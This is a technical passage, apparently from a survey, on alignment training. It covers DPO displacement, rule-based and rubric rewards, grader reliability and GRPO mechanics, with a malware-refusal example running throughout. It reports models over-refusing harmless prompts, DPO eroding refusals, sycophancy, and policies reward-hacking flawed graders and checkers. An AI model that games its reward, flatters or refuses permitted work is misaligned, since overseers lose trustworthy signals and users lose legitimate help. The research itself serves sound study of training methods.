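$H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings across the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. The researchers sorted a public preference dataset by this score and trained on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in higher-scoring groups and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict displacement.

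DPO made two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even though the training was meant only to make them refuse. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge classified each response as a refusal or not. The preference pairs ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked the responses when both were refusals or neither was. After training, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

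Both models refused most requests before training, so over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training on those pairs alone lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Breaking ties at random made little difference, so the reward model did not cause the drop. The starting models had written all the responses, so training on a policy's own initial responses does not prevent the problem.

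The malware rule is vulnerable to this failure. To remove moralising, a developer might train on many pairs in which a brief refusal is preferred to one that lectures. Both responses in each pair are refusals, so the model might end up supplying the malware.

Rafailov and colleagues argue in *From r to Q* that some fall in the chosen response's probability is to be expected. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward equals −β times the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy, so it can't be positive. Developers often make the reference model by SFT on the chosen responses. Its own responses then resemble the chosen ones, which must lose probability on average if the policy changes at all. SFT can't be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in models that hadn't undergone SFT. Which responses gain the lost probability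 matters more than the fall itself. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which reviews the competing explanations, notes that DPO tends to harm mathematics and reasoning, where only a few responses are correct and so there are few good responses to which the lost probability can move.

### Changing the loss

Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in the derivation with another measure of drift. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, works like DPO with a separate β for each response, which grows as that response loses probability. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with each loss to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the results with the starting model's summaries. The DPO summaries won 51.8% of comparisons after one pass through the data, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. The SquaredPO summaries won between 50.6% and 51.0% throughout.

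Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. But a win rate of 51% is hardly better than a tie, and after one pass the two methods scored about the same on general benchmarks, so the new loss mainly prevented the damage from training too long.

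*ACPO* (2026) constrains the two halves of the loss differently, in models that process images as well as text. Under ordinary DPO, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose, then fell back to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. Implicit rewards start at zero, so nearly all of the margin came from suppressing the rejected responses. With the constraint, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose to about +8.5 and stayed there.

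On-policy algorithms don't completely remove the problem either. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that GRPO can also lower the probability of correct responses, or barely raise it. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds the same in models that use a search tool, and traces it partly to wrong responses that resemble right ones. Displacement therefore seems to come from pushing some responses down, which both losses do. On-policy training can detect it, however, because if a model began to comply with malware requests, its next responses would include compliant ones and the judge would score them badly.

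### An output format that DPO lost

A strict output format makes this kind of drift easy to count. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker settings. A valid answer is a pair of coordinates in square brackets and nothing else. The reward came from a map of the settings listeners liked, built from about 90,000 user judgements.

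Under GRPO, the policy received this reward for each well-formed answer it wrote and −1 for each malformed one. For DPO, the starting model wrote candidate answers in advance. High-scoring answers became chosen responses, and malformed or low-scoring ones became rejected responses. Where the model had missed the best settings on the map, the researchers added them to the chosen set. They then tested both methods with different values of the KL coefficient β on requests about vocal clarity, which they had kept out of training. The table gives the share of answers in a valid format.

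| β | GRPO, 0.5 billion parameters | GRPO, 1.5 billion | DPO, 0.5 billion | DPO, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

The row for β = 0 isn't evidence against DPO, because the researchers' DPO loss is then log 2 for every policy. It has no gradient and can't train anything. GRPO with β = 0 loses only its KL penalty and still learns from the reward.

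The other rows do show a real weakness of fixed datasets, which contain only a few of the many possible malformed answers. GRPO penalises whichever ones the policy produces. However, the comparison doesn't isolate how much this contributes to the gap, because the two methods also use different losses and only GRPO has an explicit penalty for bad format. The models are also small, the task is narrow, and the researchers repeated only their best combined run with different random seeds.

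That combined run applied DPO after GRPO, using answers from the GRPO-trained model. In the larger model, it raised the preference score from 0.52 to 0.60, where 1 is the setting listeners liked best, and every answer kept a valid format. When the GRPO run had sampled four answers per prompt instead of sixteen, the same procedure cut valid answers from 100% to 78%. DPO can therefore preserve a format the model has already learned, but not reliably.

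### Ranking unfamiliar responses

DPO's implicit reward can score any response, so researchers can check how well it ranks responses it wasn't trained on. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared it with separate reward models trained on the same pairs. On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were equally accurate. On other datasets, the separate reward models were more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, with an average advantage of 3 percentage points and a maximum of 7.

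Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on wording. A separate reward model scores a response from the hidden embedding of the whole text, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of the particular tokens used. Two ways of saying the same thing can use different tokens at the same position, and because those tokens share a fixed total probability, raising the probability of one may lower that of the other.

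Researchers trained a separate reward model and DPO's implicit reward on four handwritten expressions of agreement, labelled chosen, and four of disagreement, labelled rejected. Both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so training had led the implicit reward to score paraphrases of the rejected view higher. Eight fixed sentences are an extreme case, and the results on real data are less one-sided. Separate reward models usually did better when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit reward did as well or better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics or code.

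A model can also rank responses well without being able to write good ones. The same researchers used the DPO loss to train a model on routes through a network of points, where a valid route visits every point once and returns to its start. The model ranked valid routes above invalid ones in 99.3% of test pairs but never wrote a valid route. It could fit the preference pairs by changing the routes' relative probabilities while every valid route remained very unlikely.

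The reverse can happen too. When Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on news articles, the implicit reward ranked summaries less accurately than a separate reward model. In the original DPO study, Rafailov and colleagues also moved from Reddit posts to news articles, but they evaluated the summaries the policies wrote. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO, even though PPO had trained on additional prompts. The studies used different models, and a weak PPO run could explain part of the gap, but ranking accuracy is an imperfect guide to what a policy will write.

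### Better pairs, a larger β and an added likelihood term

A defender of DPO could reply that these failures come from careless use, and that a developer can avoid most of them with a larger β, well-chosen pairs, or an extra loss term that keeps the chosen response likely.

A larger β makes the loss level off at a smaller margin, so the policy needn't move as far, but β doesn't control the direction in which it moves. In the three-response example, the policy that writes malware has zero loss for any positive β. In the audio study, raising β from 0.1 to 1.0 steadily improved the smaller model's format, but the larger model's format score rose from 0% to 69% and then fell to 10%.

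Better pairs help much more. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, and preferred the safer response unless both were safe. Their changes to the DPO recipe, with PPO for comparison, had these effects:

| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
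| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO with fresh responses, after four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO after SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Careful selection fixed most of the safety problem, but helpfulness collapsed without the pairs of two safe responses, which were the only ones that taught the model to be helpful as well as safe. The refusal experiment points to the same conflict. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores reversed the damage and raised refusal rates, but refusals became rarer again when Razin and colleagues kept more than 15%. The filter mostly removes pairs of two refusals. For the malware rule, those are the pairs that teach brevity and a non-judgemental tone, so a model trained on the filtered dataset could learn whether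 to refuse while learning little about either.

Accurate labels aren't sufficient either. Xu and colleagues built preference pairs for competitive programming problems from correct and incorrect programs in an existing dataset. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT. After DPO, it solved none, and much of its output was meaningless code.

The third remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, with a constant λ for its strength:

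$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

This term penalises any fall in the chosen response's probability, which the margin alone does not. In the refusal experiment, it stopped refusals from becoming rarer without discarding any pairs, though it increased their frequency less than filtering did. But it also trains the model to copy everything else in the chosen response, including its accidental features, and it directly supports the probability only of responses in the data. If a particular brief refusal starts at a probability of 0.02 and stays there, the distribution of the other 0.98 still depends on how the weight changes affect responses that are not in the data.

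## How a written rule becomes a reward

A preference pair compares two particular responses, but on-policy training needs a score for any response the policy might write. The developer therefore has to turn the written rule into a function that takes a response and returns a number. This means choosing what to check in the response, what will check it, and how to combine the results. These choices define the training signal, but they don't determine where the responses come from or which loss uses the score.

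### From a format check to a whole constitution

Rule-based rewards differ mainly in how much judgement the grading involves. Grading by a program involves none. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, call a criterion mechanical if a computer can check it from the response's text, as with word counts, forbidden terms and valid formats. Training on checkable instructions uses only mechanical criteria, and the format penalty in the loudspeaker study was also mechanical.

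Programs can also enforce more elaborate rules, but only as well as the rules are coded. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) converts written policies into code that scores responses exactly. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model against seven faulty checkers, each corrupting one stage of the scoring, while the exact checker also scored every response. Compared with training on the exact checker, one fault lowered the true reward in every repeat of the experiment.

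The narrowest question for a judge is a single statement to mark true or false. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such criteria *atomic* and includes OpenAI's rule-based rewards among them. A *weighted rubric* is a list of criteria, often specific to one prompt, each with a number for its importance.

The grader has the most discretion when it receives a whole policy or constitution, as some judges in character training do, because it must find the relevant passages, interpret them and settle any conflicts. Mu and colleagues object that earlier methods relied on guidelines such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which leave the model to decide what counts as harm. A developer can reduce this discretion by splitting the document up. *QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn the principles of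 helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness into 167 questions, some answered yes or no and others graded from A to F.

| Grader | What it might receive for the malware rule | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A limit of 20 words | Nothing |
| Model with propositions | "The response criticises the user's morals" | Whether the statement is true |
| Model with a weighted rubric | Several criteria for this request, with weights | Whether each criterion holds, and sometimes how they add up |
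| Model with a constitution | The developer's whole policy | Which parts apply, what they mean here and how to balance them |

### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

The method begins with two documents, a *content policy* that sorts requests into categories and a *behaviour policy* that assigns a type of response to each category. In one example from Mu and colleagues, "give me a malware program in C++" falls under criminal advice and should get a *hard refusal*, the brief refusal described earlier. Harmless requests that look similar should get a full answer. A user who expresses a wish to self-harm should get a *soft refusal*, which acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help, but doesn't provide methods.

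The researchers broke the behaviour policy into 21 propositions. Ranking rules then sort the combinations of true and false propositions into five classes: ideal, acceptable apart from style, unacceptable, illogical and disallowed. For a hard refusal, an ideal response apologises, says the model can't comply and adds nothing else. Judgemental language makes the response unacceptable, and working malware makes it disallowed.

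A language model grades each proposition after reading a few examples, and it may answer only "yes" or "no". The method uses the probability of "yes" instead of the answer itself, so a doubtful case can count as 0.6. To get the probability of a class, the method multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions and rescales the results across the classes. Each of these proposition and class probabilities is a *feature* of the response. A hard refusal has 20 features, 15 from propositions and five from classes.

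Mu and colleagues used a grader with no safety training because it labelled disallowed content more precisely. Dineen and colleagues made a similar choice because safety-trained models often refuse to judge harmful text.

The total reward is a sum:

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y) = R_{\mathrm{rm}}(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the score from a reward model that learned only from comparisons of helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is a feature and $w_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers needed responses in a known order. They prompted a model to write four responses to each safety prompt. For a malware request, these might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with random faults such as moralising, and one response containing the malware. The ranking rules put the four in order, and a *hinge loss* measures how far the total reward departs from that order:

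$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in\mathcal{D}} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\mathrm{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

In each pair from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the reward for $y_a$ exceeds the reward for $y_b$ by at least 1. Because there are few weights to adjust, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough.

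The table applies the formula to three responses to the malware request. It includes only four features, and all the numbers are invented, including the weights in the column headings.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Apologises (+0.5) | Refuses (+1.5) | Judgemental (−2) | Contains malware (−4) | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Lecture | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 |
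| Working code | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The lecture, for example, gets 0.6 + 0.1 + 1.35 − 1.8 = 0.25. On helpfulness alone, the code would rank first and the brief refusal last, and the average hinge loss over the three pairs would be about 2.07. The rule terms reverse the order and bring the loss to zero. If the weight for judgemental language were only −0.5, the brief refusal would still score higher than the lecture, 2.35 to 1.6, but the gap would be less than 1, so the loss for that pair would be 0.25. Fitting would then make the weight more negative.

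The size of the weights matters as well as their order, because the helpfulness score can outweigh the rule terms. Mu and colleagues tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for the ideal class to −1 for the disallowed class. When a request called for a hard refusal, only 2.9% of the trained model's responses had the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by ten raised this to 67.5%, and fitted weights gave 76.7%.

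### Results against human safety data

The main experiment compared three models of about GPT-4's size. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from safety comparisons by annotators who rated responses from 1 to 7. These annotators knew the policies well and had worked on similar prompts for months. The third model used the rule-based reward. The human evaluation is the blind grading mentioned earlier. The WildChat column comes from an automatic grader and covers only unsafe requests.

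| Training | Avoids unsafe content, human evaluation | Avoids over-refusal, human evaluation | Avoids unsafe content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| With rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The human-data model never produced unsafe content in the human evaluation, but it refused about 15% of harmless prompts. The rule-based model was slightly less safe but refused only 3%. Mu and colleagues combine the two human measures in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 97.1 for the rule-based model and 91.7 for the human-data model. This score understates the value of safety training. The helpfulness-only model gets 95.8, although it produced unsafe content for almost a third of WildChat's unsafe requests. Most prompts in the human evaluation were harmless, and the standard errors suggest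 that the safety percentage includes them.

In the smaller models for which Mu and colleagues give figures, the rule-based model was also less reliable in the style of its refusals. When a request called for a hard refusal, 76.7% of its responses had the ideal style, compared with 93.8% for the human-data model. For the malware rule, that would mean substantially more refusals that were too long or had the wrong tone. General abilities hardly changed. The rule-based model scored 74.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the helpfulness-only model scored 75.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

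All three models trained with PPO on their own responses, so the comparison tests the reward signal rather than the loss or the source of the responses. However, the models began from different SFT examples. A further run avoids this problem by adding the rule terms to the human-data model's reward and changing nothing else. In the smaller models, this corrected much of the excess caution, raising avoidance of over-refusal from 75.3% to 91.7%, but it also reduced avoidance of unsafe content from 99.3% to 96.2%.

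The study had no DPO arm, so it can't show that rule-based rewards are more faithful than DPO. Its automatic evaluation reused the reward's propositions, although on new prompts and with yes-or-no answers instead of weighted probabilities. Meta's Llama Guard 2, an outside classifier, also rated the rule-based model safe on about 95% of the WildChat prompts. But it rated the helpfulness-only model safe on 86%, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on the grader.

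### What comparisons can lose

Mu and colleagues argue that developers lose information when they convert instructions into comparison data and train a reward model on it. The comparisons have to cover every instruction in suitable proportions, or the reward model learns a different rule. Their main evidence is the first human-data model described earlier, which refused every harmless prompt.

The researchers had told annotators to collect varied responses, but not how often the bad responses to a harmless prompt should include a refusal. Only a third of harmless prompts had one, so the data contained three times as many refusals with high ratings as with low ones. Although safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, this imbalance made the policy refuse everything. The researchers repaired the data by replacing one inferior response to each harmless prompt with a stock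 refusal, and the repaired data produced the 84.7% above. With a rule-based reward, nobody has to anticipate this problem, because the policy loses points whenever it refuses a harmless prompt during training.

The argument applies at least as strongly to DPO, which learns the rule only from pairs. But the failure came from poor coverage, and better comparisons removed most of it. Rule Based Rewards also needs comparisons to fit its weights, but the researchers generated those comparisons from the rules, so that each kind of fault had examples, and used them to set only about 20 numbers. A DPO developer could generate pairs the same way, though the study didn't test this.

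OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues further that when a specification is used only to produce labels, the model never receives it and has to "reverse engineer" the intended behaviour from examples. By this standard, rule-based rewards lose information too. In the worked example, the policy would receive a score of 0.25 for its lecture, but no indication that moralising was the reason. To learn that, it would have to write a version without the moralising and receive a higher score.

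Some of the loss is reversible. *AutoRule* (2025) has a model extract explicit rules from preference data, then rewards the policy for each rule a judge finds it followed.

### Rubrics for individual prompts

Mu and colleagues' propositions are the same for every request of a given type, which suits refusals. A medical question needs criteria of its own. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response satisfies:

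$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Each $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets criterion $j$, and 0 otherwise. One prompt is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. Under its rubric, a response earns 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 2 for explaining what the patient's base deficit indicates. Using a program to check for a single correct answer is the special case with one criterion.

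In another version, the judge reads the whole rubric and combines the criteria itself into one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues tested this version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with scoring criteria written by doctors. They trained every model except the first with GRPO.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, by SFT | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
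| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a model without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric by a model with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |

Both the rubric format and the reference answer helped. Using a rubric without a reference raised the score by about 8 points over using the judge's overall rating, and the reference added nearly 4 more. The weights seemed to matter little, since removing the importance labels in a separate test raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics, so it may favour models that learned from them.

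A weighted sum also hides which criteria a response failed. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that different sets of verdicts can produce the same reward. For example, if brevity and a kind tone were worth 2 points each, a short, unkind response would score the same as a long, kind one. The paper instead estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. This raised the average score across four datasets by 1.7 points over standard GRPO.

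Other researchers combine scores differently, so that strength in one area can't make up for a serious failure in another. Liu and Wang rank responses by the number of hard rules they satisfy and use graded qualities only to break ties. *QA-LIGN* caps the total at the harmlessness score, however helpful the response is.

A reward for subtle behaviour may need several terms, each penalising or discouraging responses that the others would let through. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) uses five to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinion regardless of the evidence. The first two reward the policy for keeping close to the answer it would give without pressure and for following the evidence in the prompt. A vague, neutral response could still do fairly well on both, so a third rewards taking the position the evidence supports. A fourth penalises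 evasive, agreeable responses, which remained a risk, and a fifth rewards factual accuracy in mathematics and physics. The researchers chose the weights by experiment. Their main measures closely match the reward's own terms, so the better evidence comes from a separate test with kinds of pressure that the training data lacked, where one form of sycophancy fell by up to 17 points.

DPO can also use rubric scores. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses the same score to choose the best and worst responses for DPO pairs and to reward responses in GRPO. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) ranks responses with checklists to create preference-tuning data.

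### How often graders are wrong

Every model-graded reward depends on the grader's accuracy. Mu and colleagues measured theirs on 518 responses that they had labelled by hand, and the average rose with the size of the grader:

| Grader size | Mean accuracy on propositions |
|---|---|
| Extra small | 43.8% |
| Small | 68.1% |
| Medium | 74.8% |
| Large | 93.6% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss. Even the largest grader's accuracy was 99.6% for threatening language, but 91.2% for judgemental language and 82.9% for whether a response fully answered the request. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers had tuned the grader's prompts on the same collection. In the worked example, a grader that mistakenly gave the lecture's moralising a probability of 0.1 would raise the lecture's reward from 0.25 to 1.85, close to the brief refusal's 2.2.

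A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of responses can also overstate its accuracy during training, because the policy shifts towards whatever the grader wrongly approves. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. On medical responses the models produced before this training, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria, and the stronger grader agreed on 92%.

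Every 25 steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as satisfied. With the weak grader, the whole panel rejected 39% of these at the start of medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders mistakenly accepted responses that met only part of a criterion, credited points that a response never stated, and treated a related topic as a match.

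A better grader can't fix an incomplete rubric. After medical training with the stronger grader, the panel preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when it judged without it. The trained model's responses were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. In a sample of the rubrics, about 90% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% penalised faults or checked correctness. The malware rule is mostly about what to leave out, so a rubric for it would need explicit penalties for moralising, padding and code.

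Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same model with five different judges and found that the final scores varied substantially. Averaging the judges' scores didn't beat the best single judge, but giving more weight to confident judges and discarding responses on which the judges disagreed did. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that even leading models are substantially noisy when they check detailed criteria for research and coding tasks. Checking many criteria at once saves effort but reduces accuracy.

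A grader that predicts human preferences well may still be a poor source of reward. Liu and Wang compared several rubric-based graders, including some that judge two responses side by side. When the most accurate of these side-by-side graders supplied the reward for GRPO, the trained policy produced responses that claimed to follow the instructions, but it followed checkable instructions less well than before training.

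### Giving the grader the whole policy

In deliberative alignment, a model first answers safety prompts that include the relevant policy text, and reasons about that text in writing. The developers then remove the policy text from the prompts and use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without it. During reinforcement learning, a reward model that is given the policy scores the responses. OpenAI used this method for its o-series reasoning models. In later work on open models, the training examples often come from a stronger model instead, as *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes.

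OpenAI kept this structure for GPT-5 but changed the rule. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced the decision to refuse or comply with a reward for being as helpful as safety allows:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for a response that follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation, and in between for a minor one. The helpfulness score $h$ is higher for a response that answers the request or offers a useful alternative. As an invented example, suppose a bare refusal of the malware request has $h = 0.2$, a refusal that also explains how to defend against such malware has $h = 0.6$, and working code has $h = 1$. If both refusals have $s = 1$ and the code has $s = 0$, the rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.

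Under Mu and colleagues' policy, adding anything to a brief refusal was a fault, but here it can triple the reward. Two models could therefore each follow their own specification faithfully and answer the malware request differently. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift in safety training from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change by training two models that differed only in their safety training. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear. For plainly malicious requests, safety was similar overall but slightly lower in the illicit activity category. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than a point on a four-point scale, but some of that gain came from the scale's definition, which gives a hard refusal the lowest score.

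As a more independent check, human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Both models went through SFT and then reinforcement learning, so this result, like Mu and colleagues', is about the rule and the reward signal.

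## How on-policy training uses the reward, and when it learns nothing

The policy writes several responses to a prompt, and a program or judge scores them. The training algorithm calculates how far each score is above or below the expected score, then changes the weights to make the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely. The cycle repeats with responses from the changed policy.

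### The policy gradient and PPO

The cycle tries to increase the average reward, $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. The weights affect only the probabilities in this sum, because the score of a given response is fixed. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

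This is the *policy gradient*, an average over the policy's own responses. A few samples therefore give an estimate of it, and the reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can come from a word counter or a judge.

The estimate is noisy. If every response scores between 8 and 10, each update strongly pushes up the probability of every sampled response, but only the small differences between scores distinguish better responses from worse ones. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each reward and train on the result, called the *advantage*. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response leaves the average gradient unchanged, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses.

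PPO estimates the baseline with a second network, which learns to predict rewards during training. It also takes several update steps on each batch, so the policy drifts away from the version that wrote the responses, $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. PPO tracks this drift for each token with the ratio $\rho_t$ of the token's new probability to its old one, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

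where $A$ is the advantage and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the token is 20% likelier than before, so the batch pushes it no further. For a token with a negative advantage, the push stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

Clipping limits how much one batch can change the policy, while the KL penalty limits the policy's total drift from the reference model. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) explains that the penalty stops the policy from degenerating into gibberish that scores well only because the reward is flawed. Some recent GRPO runs omit the penalty, so if the policy starts to write an undesirable response, only the reward discourages it.

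### Eight responses to one request

GRPO replaces PPO's second network with a comparison inside a group. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and standardises their rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of response $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective.

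Suppose the policy writes eight responses to the malware request. Two are brief refusals that satisfy the rule and score 1. The other six, five lectures and one piece of working code, score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75}$, or about 0.433. Each brief refusal has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. The code is worse than a lecture but gets the same penalty, because a pass-or-fail reward gives every failure the same score.

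Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show what these advantages do together. If $k$ of the $G$ responses pass, the first update on a freshly sampled group is exactly

$$g = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_{+} - \bar s_{-}\big)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the averages of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the passing and failing responses. The fraction in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.5 for an even split, 0.433 in the example, 0.33 for a single success and zero when all eight agree.

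Dividing by $\sigma$ gives rare successes extra weight, so a lone success among eight has an advantage of +2.65. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division. Bay and Yearick compared the two in a simulation with 6,000 prompts, each represented by one adjustable number. On the quarter of prompts that began hardest, GRPO reached a 99% success rate and Dr. GRPO 88%. The gap could differ in a real model, which shares its weights across prompts.

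### The policy's own failures and someone else's

GRPO's update formula closely resembles DPO's, since both raise the log-probability of better responses and lower that of worse ones. But the policy itself generated the responses that GRPO penalises, and this affects what the penalty does.

In the example, the five lectures receive a combined advantage of −2.9 and the code receives −0.58. The total penalty for each kind of failure is proportional to how often the policy commits it. Once lectures become rare, few groups contain one, so training does less to discourage them.

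A stored rejected response gets no such adjustment. Suppose another model wrote the lecture in a preference pair, and its style is so unlike the policy's that the policy gives it a probability of one in a million. The pair still starts with the usual DPO weight of 0.5. Cutting the lecture's probability to one in ten billion adds 9.2 to the margin, but a user would see no difference because the policy almost never wrote that lecture. The policy's own lectures become rarer only if they share enough with the stored one for the update to carry over. The update may equally reduce something incidental, such as the other model's vocabulary.

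This contrast concerns where the responses come from. When DPO trains on pairs from the starting model, the contrast is small at first but grows as the policy changes.

### When every response gets the same score

If all eight responses fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient from the reward. The same happens if all eight succeed. Bay and Yearick call such groups *silent*. With success probability $p$, the chance of one is

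$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Share of responses that show the behaviour | Silent groups, 8 samples | Silent groups, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 30% | 6% | almost none |
| 99% | 92% | 53% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At an expression rate of 30%, about 94% of groups contain both successes and failures, so nearly every prompt contributes to training. At 1%, about 92% of groups contain no example of the behaviour. Training can't start at exactly zero, but it can start at 1%, because the remaining 8% of groups strongly reward the behaviour and each gain makes the next success more likely.

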